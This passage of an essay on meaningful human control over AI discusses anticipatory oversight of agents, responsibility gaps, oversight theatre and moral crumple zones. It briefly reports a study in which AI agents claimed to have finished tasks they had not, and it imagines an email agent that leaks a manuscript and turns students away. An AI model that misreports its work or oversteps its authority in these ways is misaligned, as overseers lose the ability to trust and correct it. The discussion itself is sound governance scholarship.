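The research leader would be appalled, because she considers supervising her students one of her main duties. But she might well have approved all 14 refusals if the agent had asked her about them one at a time. She would not have noticed the problem from a monthly total either, since declining 40% of requests is reasonable for a busy person. She discovers it only by comparing the refusals with what she cares about.

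She had never written in the agenda that supervision matters, because it seemed obvious. She now adds that students' requests take priority over new requests from journalists, and that the agent must ask her before it declines the same student twice in a row. The following week she checks whether the share of refusals has fallen.

In the first week the agent may have followed the agenda perfectly without tracking her reason for seeing students. The agenda and the refusals would have been the same if she had cared nothing about them. After the revision, the agent's behaviour depends on that reason, provided the agent responds to the new wording.

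The 14 students had still been turned away before she looked. When she hasn't thought of a harm in advance, anticipatory oversight therefore catches it no sooner than the periodic reviews it is meant to improve on. She can reduce the delay by following Baum and colleagues' suggestions to test a draft agenda on simulated messages, inspect the record at several intervals, some of them short, and include triggers that respond to patterns as well as to single messages, though these triggers can only catch patterns that somebody thought to look for.

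The delay matters more when she can't repair the damage. She can meet a student next week instead. But Baum and colleagues also imagine the agent forwarding an unpublished manuscript half a dozen times, each time because a correspondent has a plausible reason to see it, and revising the agenda afterward won't make the manuscript confidential again.

A simpler approach is to give the agent less authority as the risk increases. Liu and Xu (2025) propose three levels in *Human-controllable AI*. At low risk, as in basic customer support, AI can decide routine matters by itself. At moderate risk, as in content moderation, it may propose decisions, but a person must supervise. At high risk, as with surgical robots, it only supports a person, who makes the final decision.

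This would work well for the manuscript. Sending unpublished work outside the group is risky and rare, so the leader could approve each case without losing much time. It would help the students less, because declining one meeting is a routine matter that Liu and Xu would leave to the AI. Sorting tasks by risk does not reveal harm that results from many low-risk decisions combined. The two proposals are compatible, since an agenda can make every high-risk step a trigger for handing back control.

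### What the technology must make possible

An agenda is only a statement of intentions unless it affects what the agent does. Developers can train the agent to respond to it, build restrictions into the agent's decision-making, or restrict the agent from outside, for example by denying it access to certain files. Baum and colleagues set three requirements for these mechanisms.

The leader must be able to articulate the agenda as reasons, with their exceptions and relative importance. A flat list of rules would not be enough, nor would a numerical target that doesn't show why a restriction exists. She should also be able to mark questions she hasn't decided yet.

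**Inspectability** requires that the person overseeing the agent be able to compare its actions with the agenda, both one at a time and across many actions. A system that produced a million correct justifications would fail this requirement if no human could read them.

The agent's agenda must be modifiable, meaning that the overseer can change a single consideration and have the change reliably take effect before her next inspection. If every change required retraining the whole system, she would be inspecting behaviour that followed an agenda she had already replaced.

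Baum and colleagues cite two studies that suggest these demands will be hard to meet. Kilov and others found that language models handled neatly written ethical cases well but had trouble picking out the morally relevant facts from a noisy context. An agent might, for example, miss a student's plea for help in the ninth paragraph of an email about printer access. Shapira and others deliberately tried to make working agents misbehave, and found that some reported finishing a task when the state of the computer system showed that they had not. The leader's record therefore can't consist only of the agent's reports about itself.

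### Strict moral answerability

Suppose the research leader writes a good agenda and inspects the record every week, but the agent still exposes a confidential draft in a way nobody could have foreseen. This looks like a responsibility gap, because she didn't control the leak, didn't expect it, and wasn't careless.

Baum and colleagues argue that she must still answer for it, because of what they call strict moral answerability. Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, holds that a person is morally answerable for a harm if:

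1. they caused it or contributed to it; and
2. they had a duty to guard against that kind of harm.

Answerability of this kind is "strict" because a person can owe others an explanation without having been at fault. Kiener uses the philosopher Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. Every driver has a duty to guard against collisions, so the child's parents can ask him to account for what happened. He owes them an answer, even if he can only say that he did his best and that the accident was beyond his control. He can avoid blame by showing that he took care, whereas under strict liability in law that evidence would make no difference.

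Kiener builds on the legal philosopher John Gardner's point that a reason does not disappear when we fail to do what it favours. If a parent had a reason to take the children to the beach today and couldn't, the parent has a reason to take them tomorrow, or at least to apologise. Similarly, the driver's reason to avoid hitting people now gives him a reason to do the next best thing, which includes answering to the family. If he called the death bad luck and said it had nothing to do with him, he would disrespect them.

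Kiener presents this as the best explanation of such cases, not as a proof. The parents can demand that the driver justify his conduct, but they could not demand this of a passer-by who saw the accident. Since the passer-by would also owe them ordinary decency, this difference gives Kiener's explanation some support against a sceptic who says that decency is all the driver owes them.

A more direct objection comes from the philosopher David Shoemaker, who thinks people are answerable for what they did only if they had an opportunity to respond to the reasons against it. If the harm was unforeseeable, they had no such opportunity. Kiener replies that they had an opportunity earlier, when they could take precautions. The research leader has this opportunity every time she writes or revises the agenda.

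If Kiener is right, whenever a harm falls within someone's duties, that person owes the injured person an account. This would close what Santoni de Sio and Mecacci call the moral accountability gap, but it wouldn't settle who should pay compensation or give us anyone to blame. Kiener replies that once people have a fair and workable practice of answering to one another, it is unclear why we would still need blame, unless their answers reveal a fault. Oimann and Tollon (2025), in *Responsibility gaps and technology*, likewise locate the problem in how we think about responsibility rather than in the technology.

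Strict answerability closes the gap, but it is weak evidence that the agent is under control. The lorry driver is answerable for an accident he could not prevent, and the research leader would be answerable for the leaked draft even if the agent had ignored her agenda entirely.

It also makes many people answerable. After a crash involving a self-driving vehicle, Kiener's conditions could cover the engineers, testers, compliance officers, interface designers, safety consultants and users. Each would be fully answerable, because sharing responsibility does not reduce anyone's own. Kiener sees a dilemma, since holding everyone to account is impractical and singling out a few people arbitrarily is unjust. He suggests that approaching those with the greatest responsibility first may be less arbitrary, and that people can also volunteer to answer. Baum and colleagues regard the problem as manageable,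 because deciding who should answer first is easier than finding a responsible person where there is none.

### Four ways to fail

Baum and colleagues use the cycle of writing, acting and inspecting to work out who should be held responsible for what. They identify four failures, any of which could lead the agent to turn students away.

| Failure | How it might happen | Who answers |
|---|---|---|
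| Specification | The agenda leaves out supervision | The research leader |
| Translation | The software reduces "give students priority" to a rule about messages with "student" in the subject line | The provider |
| Compliance | The agent has a usable version of the instruction but doesn't follow it | The provider |
| Inspection | The leader never reads the record, or the record is unreadable | The leader if she doesn't read it, the provider if nobody could |

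The leader would be accountable for leaving supervision out of her first agenda, though she might have a good excuse if she could not reasonably have expected the calendar to disadvantage students. She would lose that excuse if she saw the figures and changed nothing.

A student whose request the agent declined would see the same refusal in all four cases. To tell the cases apart, someone needs the agenda as it stood that week, the version the software passed to the agent, and a record of what the agent did. Even then, translation and compliance failures may look like an ordinary malfunction with no one obviously at fault.

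Students also need to be able to complain. Baum and colleagues acknowledge that a readable record is not enough, and that the people an agent affects need recognised standing and resources to challenge it. A doctoral student may hesitate to complain about the agent of the person who will write her references.

### Luck and the appearance of control

One objection is that anticipatory oversight makes responsibility depend on luck. Two research leaders might write the same agenda with the same care, but only one might receive a message that the agenda doesn't cover, and only she would then have a harm to answer for.

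Baum and colleagues accept that the luck remains, but argue that it now lies in whether the agenda happened to anticipate the right cases, rather than in whether the agent happened to act well. On their view, luck can affect whether the leader is able to justify what happened or can only excuse it, but it does not turn an omission she could not have recognised into a fault. Accepting some luck is part of taking on any role. This is a good reply to the worry about unfair blame. The two leaders' situations still differ, since only one of them has to face an injured person, but the same is true of two equally careful lorry drivers when only one of them hits someone.

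The other objection is that the procedure could create an illusion of control. An organisation could produce a detailed agenda, a log of inspections and a history of revisions without changing anything the agent does. Baum and colleagues call this "oversight theatre" and concede that their proposal doesn't rule it out, but reply that their demands make it easier to recognise. A real agenda contains reasons as well as a checklist, a real inspection looks for patterns across many actions, and the leader remains answerable however complete the paperwork is.

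That last point gives her a motive to take the work seriously, but it doesn't help anyone tell when she hasn't. An outsider would learn more by testing tracking directly, changing one consideration in the agenda to see whether the agent's behaviour changes. They could also check whether any inspection had ever led to a revision.

Oversight can become theatre without anyone intending to deceive. Anticipatory oversight reduces the need to watch the agent as it works, but the leader still has to read records week after week. Most will show nothing wrong, so she may gradually start to skim them. Baum and colleagues recognise that a person without support will fail at this even if the technology is sound, and they want employers to treat the time it takes as non-negotiable.

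### When the demands cannot be met

Baum and colleagues argue that if a high-risk agent needs anticipatory oversight, organisations should delay deploying it until the technology can meet the three demands, rather than lower the standard. They think the record of working agents suggests that the technology does not yet meet the demands in full. In their view, whether deploying such an agent too early would also break Article 14 of the EU's AI Act depends on the case, because the Act requires oversight in proportion to the risks, the system's autonomy and the context.

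Baum and colleagues' conclusion is conditional and applies to high-risk systems. Their main example, an agent that answers a professor's email, may not be high-risk, so the argument may not rule out using it. The proposal also covers only a single person supervising one or more agents. It leaves out cases in which several people share the supervision, agents negotiate with one another, or the supervisor is an institution. A hospital that wanted to set terms for an agent working across several departments would need an extended version of the proposal.

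Baum and colleagues have not tested the proposal empirically. They leave open how people write such agendas in practice, which tools let them express reasons as well as rules, and how long a record can get before the person inspecting it loses concentration. Researchers could start with the last question the way they test clinicians, by giving research leaders a week of records in which an agent has declined 14 of 20 students and counting how many notice.

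## Is meaningful human control the right thing to demand?

A research leader who sets the terms for her AI agent may have meaningful human control without approving any of its messages. But many laws and policies use that phrase, or a similar one, to demand that a person review each decision before it takes effect. Critics have attacked both this demand and the demand for tracking and tracing. Some of their objections seriously weaken the case for human review but barely affect the case for tracking and tracing, and at least one does the opposite.

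### Does the phrase mean too many things?

Some critics think that "meaningful human control" covers too many arrangements to guide anyone. "Meaningful" might describe the human, since a person with no medical training can't control software that reads X-rays, whatever authority the hospital gives them. It might also describe the control, or refer to what matters in life, as when people worry that software will decide which films are worth making.

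The human in "meaningful human control" might be the designer, the operator, the government or someone the system affects. For example, a cyclist who catches a driver's eye knows that the driver has seen her, and she loses this small amount of control when nobody is driving. People also want control over different things, including a system's training data, inputs and outputs, and where people may use it.

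In 2020 Eyal Weizman, who runs an organisation that investigates war crimes, reported that the United States had revoked his permission to travel there because an algorithm had flagged him as a security threat. The official handling his case did not know why, and wanted 15 years of his travel history to find out. Giving the official more authority would not have helped, because he did not know what to correct. Weizman needed to know the grounds for the flag and have a way to contest them.

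People also want control for different purposes, and a measure that serves one may be useless for another.

| Purpose | What it calls for |
|---|---|
| Safety | Whatever arrangement leads to the least harm, with or without a person |
| Responsibility | Somebody who knows enough to answer for the outcome, perhaps far from the decision |
| Dignity | On most accounts, a person who makes the final decision |
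| Consent and democratic control | Enough openness for the people affected to challenge the system |
| Public trust | Possibly no more than the appearance of control |

These purposes can conflict when an overseer, like Ana, adds more errors than she corrects. If her errors are as serious as the system's, removing her would improve safety, but dignity may be a reason to keep her.

Even supporters of meaningful human control disagree about what it requires, as Amoroso and Tamburrini acknowledge in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*. In *Rethinking human roles in AI warfare*, Davidovic (2025) argues that people can control military AI in various ways, and that policymakers need a careful taxonomy of these before they can write rules that reduce risk.

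But a vague phrase can still name a worthwhile demand. "Fair trial" is vague too, and courts have made it usable by settling one requirement at a time. The tracking and tracing conditions attempt to do the same for control, and they answer several of the critics' questions. Under them, designers, operators and lawmakers can share control, and the mere appearance of control does not count. One critic correctly objects that a machine could satisfy the tracking condition without any human taking part in the decision, which is why the account also has a tracing condition.

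The objection is therefore strongest against policies that use the phrase without defining it, but it also somewhat weakens Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account. They want control that both avoids unreasonable risks and preserves human responsibility, and the best arrangement for one aim may not be the best for the other. Anyone who demands meaningful human control should at least state which aim comes first.

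### Is the real problem risk rather than blame?

Two philosophers think responsibility is the wrong aim to put first. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, argue that there are no responsibility gaps at all. They define such a gap as a case in which an artificial agent did something for which blame is fitting, although no human being can be blamed for it. They then argue that no case could fit this definition:

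1. If blame is fitting, there is a reason to blame someone.
2. If there is a reason to do something, it is possible to do it.
3. So if blame is fitting, it is possible to blame someone.

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks think so many people believe in responsibility gaps because they overlook two possibilities. The harm may have been an accident for which nobody deserves blame. Or somebody may be indirectly to blame, like factory safety officers who forgot a precaution and so left the machine operators unable to prevent an injury. People also tend to compare the machine with an adult. Sparrow, for example, pointed out that a soldier who did what an autonomous weapon did would face a war crimes charge. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks reply that a young child is a better comparison, because neither the child nor the machine is a moral agent, and nobody thinks blame is missing when a young child causes harm.

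They propose focusing on "control gaps" instead. An agent has a control gap if it has less control over what it does than it morally should. The standard is "moral control", the ability to recognise moral reasons and act on them. A machine that lacks this ability can still meet the standard by behaving as if it had it. A drunk driver has a control gap because he exposes other people to an unacceptable risk. A sober, careful driver dazzled by the sun may cause an equally terrible crash, but she has no control gap because the risk she imposed was acceptable.

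A control gap can exist before anything goes wrong. Suppose a hospital installs software that misses bleeding in children's brains, but no child has come in for a scan yet. No one can be blamed for harm that hasn't happened, but the hospital already has a problem it ought to fix. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks think the people who design, make and regulate artificial agents have a duty to close such gaps.

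This is an advantage of their approach. The argument that responsibility gaps are impossible is less convincing. Its second premise conflicts with Gardner's view that a reason can survive when we are unable to act on it. The argument also depends on a definition of responsibility gaps that not everyone uses. If a gap is simply a wrong for which no person meets the conditions of responsibility, there is no contradiction, because this definition does not require blame to be fitting. In *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025), Veluwenkamp himself proposes to revise the concept by dividing it into "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments".

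Veluwenkamp and Hindriks could call the remaining cases accidents, but the injured person may still want an explanation. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reject the view that the responsibility gap is a false problem, partly because blame is only one of the four kinds of responsibility that can be missing. *Reactive Attitudes and AI-Agents* examines how victims can make sense of what happened to them. Even if the risk was acceptable, telling them so may not give them much of an answer.

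The dispute affects the demand for control less than one might expect. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks list meaningful human control as one of four ways to close a control gap. The others are to make the machine a moral agent, to surround it with safety barriers, and to restrict by rules where and how it operates. If tracking applies to the whole socio-technical system, barriers and rules already count towards it, as when planners give automated cars their own lanes.

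The remaining disagreement is about whether a system that is already safe enough still needs a responsible person. Even someone who cares only about risk has a reason to want tracing, because a safe system may not stay safe. Software that has learned to associate living near a toxic factory with severe cancer will start to mislead doctors when the factory closes, and the hospital needs somebody who understands this and sees it as their job to act.

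### Can human oversight do harm?

Requiring human oversight can also make matters worse, because it can help a bad system get adopted and then provide someone to blame for it. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 documents from around the world, 23 of them proposed or enacted legislation. Canada, for example, required a human to make the final decision when federal agencies used high-risk systems. Washington State allowed agencies to use facial recognition for important decisions if those decisions were "subject to meaningful human review".

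Green found that these policies assumed people could oversee algorithms, while most of the research suggested they could not do so reliably. He concluded that the policies gave governments false confidence. An agency could adopt a flawed algorithm because a person would check it, and when the algorithm caused harm, the agency and the supplier could shift the blame to that person.

Evidence since 2022 is more mixed. Clinicians still often accept wrong advice, though visual warnings improved their reasoning in one trial, and some bail judges depart from risk scores for good reasons. The claim that people cannot oversee algorithms is now too strong, but Green's argument needs only the weaker claim that nobody should assume they can. Green's claim that oversight rules help bad systems get adopted is harder to establish. A survey of policies can show that a rule permits an algorithm if a person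 checks it, but not how many agencies would have given up the algorithm if that option had been unavailable.

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes accidents in which a human operator with little control takes the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

Elish uses the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979 as an example. The operators made it worse by shutting off emergency pumps because they thought there was too much water in the system. But the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water in the steam generator, so they had to infer the level from another tank, which stayed full. Managers had also known for weeks about the clogging that set off the accident and had kept the reactor running. Newspapers still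 reported human error as the main cause.

Her other main example is the Air France flight that crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots pulled the nose up when they needed to push it down. Two of the three had spent most of their flying hours in aircraft where pilots mainly watch the computers. Airbus knew these sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them, but had not yet done so on this aircraft. American news reports nonetheless concentrated on the pilots.

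Certification contributes to this. According to Elish, an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. When the handover itself causes the problem, the pilot is the only part of the system that can officially have failed.

Operators do not always take the blame. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave massive overdoses in six known accidents, and people blamed the manufacturer. Elish points out that the technicians could not see that anything was wrong, and that the accidents became public only after months of inquiries had traced the fault. A few well-known cases cannot show how often operators become crumple zones, but they do show how it happens. What the operator did is easier to see than the decisions that left them helpless.

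Both criticisms seriously weaken the demand for a person in the loop. They weaken tracking and tracing much less, because an operator who cannot tell what is going on does not meet the tracing condition, and naming that operator as the responsible person does not give them control. The rule that responsibility must not exceed authority, or authority exceed ability, also forbids an employer to make such an operator responsible. By these standards, meaningful human control was missing from the control room at Three Mile Island.

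The account is still weak here because a supplier can claim to satisfy tracing by producing a training certificate and a signed form in which an operator accepts responsibility, and few outsiders could prove otherwise. Green proposes that before a government agency adopts an algorithm, it should have to justify the choice in writing and provide evidence that the proposed form of oversight works. The agency could not use the algorithm until the public had reviewed and approved the justification. He presents this "institutional oversight" as a replacement for relying on a human in the loop, but it would also be a good way to check whether tracking and tracing hold. It would not protect everyone, because a majority might approve a tool that mistreats a minority.

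### What if the machine does better alone?

Human oversight may make a good automated system perform worse. The roboticist Ronald Arkin argues that it would be unethical to give up autonomous weapons if they could reduce casualties, according to Battaglia's *Personal Autonomy and Autonomous Systems* (2026). Such weapons would not get tired or frightened, and might comply with the laws of war better than soldiers do. Nobody has shown that they would, but the same argument applies to better-tested systems. Physicians who consulted CORA were right less often than CORA was. In simulations, an algorithm for New York bail decisions could have kept many more people out of jail without increasing crime. If such results hold up in practice, leaving these decisions to humans harms patients and defendants.

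The leading account avoids much of this drawback because it does not require a person to be involved in each decision. The pilot in Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's example normally defers to the collision avoidance system. A hospital could likewise let software clear low-risk scans by itself if the software responded to the right facts and somebody who understood its limits was accountable for its use.

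Demanding meaningful human control may still mean giving up some accuracy, because the most accurate system may fail the tracking condition. For example, two programs that pick out urgent brain scans might have the same scores as the two rules for telling wolves from huskies. One uses a shortcut, such as which scanner took the picture, and the other uses signs of bleeding. The shortcut is misleading for 40 of 1,000 patients.

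| | Right among 960 typical patients | Right among 40 atypical patients | Total right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut program | 960 | 0 | 960 |
| Program that looks for bleeding | 864 | 36 | 900 |

Tracking favours the program that looks for bleeding, which would misclassify 60 more patients in every 1,000 than the one that uses a shortcut. Defenders of tracking can reply that the shortcut will stop working if the hospital rearranges its scanners, and that it gives an atypical patient no chance of a correct result, however badly she is bleeding. These are good reasons, but they might not persuade the 96 typical patients whom the program that looks for bleeding misclassifies.

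The hospital could avoid the choice by running both programs and asking a doctor to read the scans on which they disagree. She would read 132 scans, or 13% of the total. These would come from the 96 typical patients whom only the shortcut program gets right and the 36 atypical patients whom only the other program gets right. The programs would share only four errors. If the doctor were right about more than 73% of the disputed scans, this arrangement would produce fewer errors than the shortcut program's 40. Real programs may not complement each other this well, but a hospital should look for an arrangement like this before it concludes that it has to give up either control or accuracy.

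John Danaher, a philosopher of technology, questions whether we should always want someone to be responsible. He argued in 2022 that some responsibility gaps are welcome because many moral choices are tragic, meaning that no decision can fully satisfy every competing consideration and whoever decides has to live with that. People cope by persuading themselves that the choice was not tragic, by accepting the burden, or by passing the decision, and the burden with it, to someone else. A machine feels no such burden, so delegating the decision to it could spare everyone, but only if we accept that nobody is then responsible for the choice.

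A doctor who has to give one organ to one of two equally deserving patients might well be glad to leave the choice to software. But somebody has to decide how the software ranks the patients, so the designers, or the hospital that instructs them, now have to make the hard choice. There is no gap in responsibility if they answer for the ranking, but if they refuse to, the patient who does not get the organ has nobody to ask for an explanation.

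Much of the benefit that Danaher describes doesn't require a responsibility gap. A hospital committee could choose the rule for allocating organs after public discussion and answer for it, and the doctor would no longer have to choose between two people she knows. Setting a general rule is probably easier to live with than deciding who gets a particular organ. Danaher's argument is therefore a good reason to relieve the person closest to the patient of responsibility, but a weaker reason to relieve everyone.

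### Are some decisions wrong to delegate at all?

Arkin's opponents include people who think that a machine should not decide whether a human being dies, however accurate it is. In 2023 the UN Secretary-General and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross declared that "human control must be retained in life and death decisions", as *Team Design Patterns for Meaningful Human Control* (2025) reports. Many who agree appeal to dignity. Battaglia sets out considerations that make up an argument of roughly this form:

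1. To respect people's dignity, whoever decides to kill them must treat them as persons and not as objects of calculation.
2. Treating someone as a person requires the capacity to recognise them as a moral equal and to answer to them.
3. Machines lack this capacity.
4. So leaving the decision to a machine violates the victim's dignity, even if the machine makes no mistakes.

Battaglia supports the second premise with the philosopher Stephen Darwall's view that moral obligations arise from demands that people can make on one another. A soldier can hear a plea for mercy as a demand on him, whereas a weapon can only process it as sound. Even if the soldier ignores the plea, he can be ashamed of doing so or try to justify it.

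Even if machines lack this capacity, a person who uses one to kill does not necessarily violate anyone's dignity. An artillery shell cannot recognise anyone either, and the gunner may never see the people it hits. If a commander sets the terms of the weapon's use and answers for the result, defenders of tracking and tracing can say that the commander made the decision and the machine carried it out. Arkin could add that if the machine kills fewer civilians, refusing to use it shows little respect for those who die as a result.

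The comparison with artillery is not quite fair, though. Whoever orders the shelling of a building has decided to attack the people in it and can ask who they are, but a commander who sends an autonomous weapon to search a valley for a week has decided only on a type of target. Nobody may ever consider the particular person the weapon selects. Officials who write a sentencing rule similarly decide about a type of defendant rather than a particular one. Article 36's original demand for control over each attack would address this concern better than tracking and tracing do.

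The argument from dignity therefore applies to the leading account, because a weapon could satisfy it even if no human ever thought about the victim. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven never treated control as enough to make a system morally good, so the argument does not refute their account, and they could accept a ban on certain uses as a further requirement. The argument also does not support putting just any person in the loop, since the person with the light bulb does not think about the victim either.

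Dignity also matters in decisions that are less final. TU Delft's *What is meaningful human control?* uses the example of a hiring algorithm that misjudges an applicant, who deserves dignified consideration from a person. Green cites a related view, that justice to individuals requires human judgement when a decision involves ethical and contextual analysis. But the case for a human decision beforehand is much stronger when no later hearing could put things right, as when the decision kills someone. For the applicant, it may be soon enough if a manager reads her application properly after she complains, provided the job is still open.
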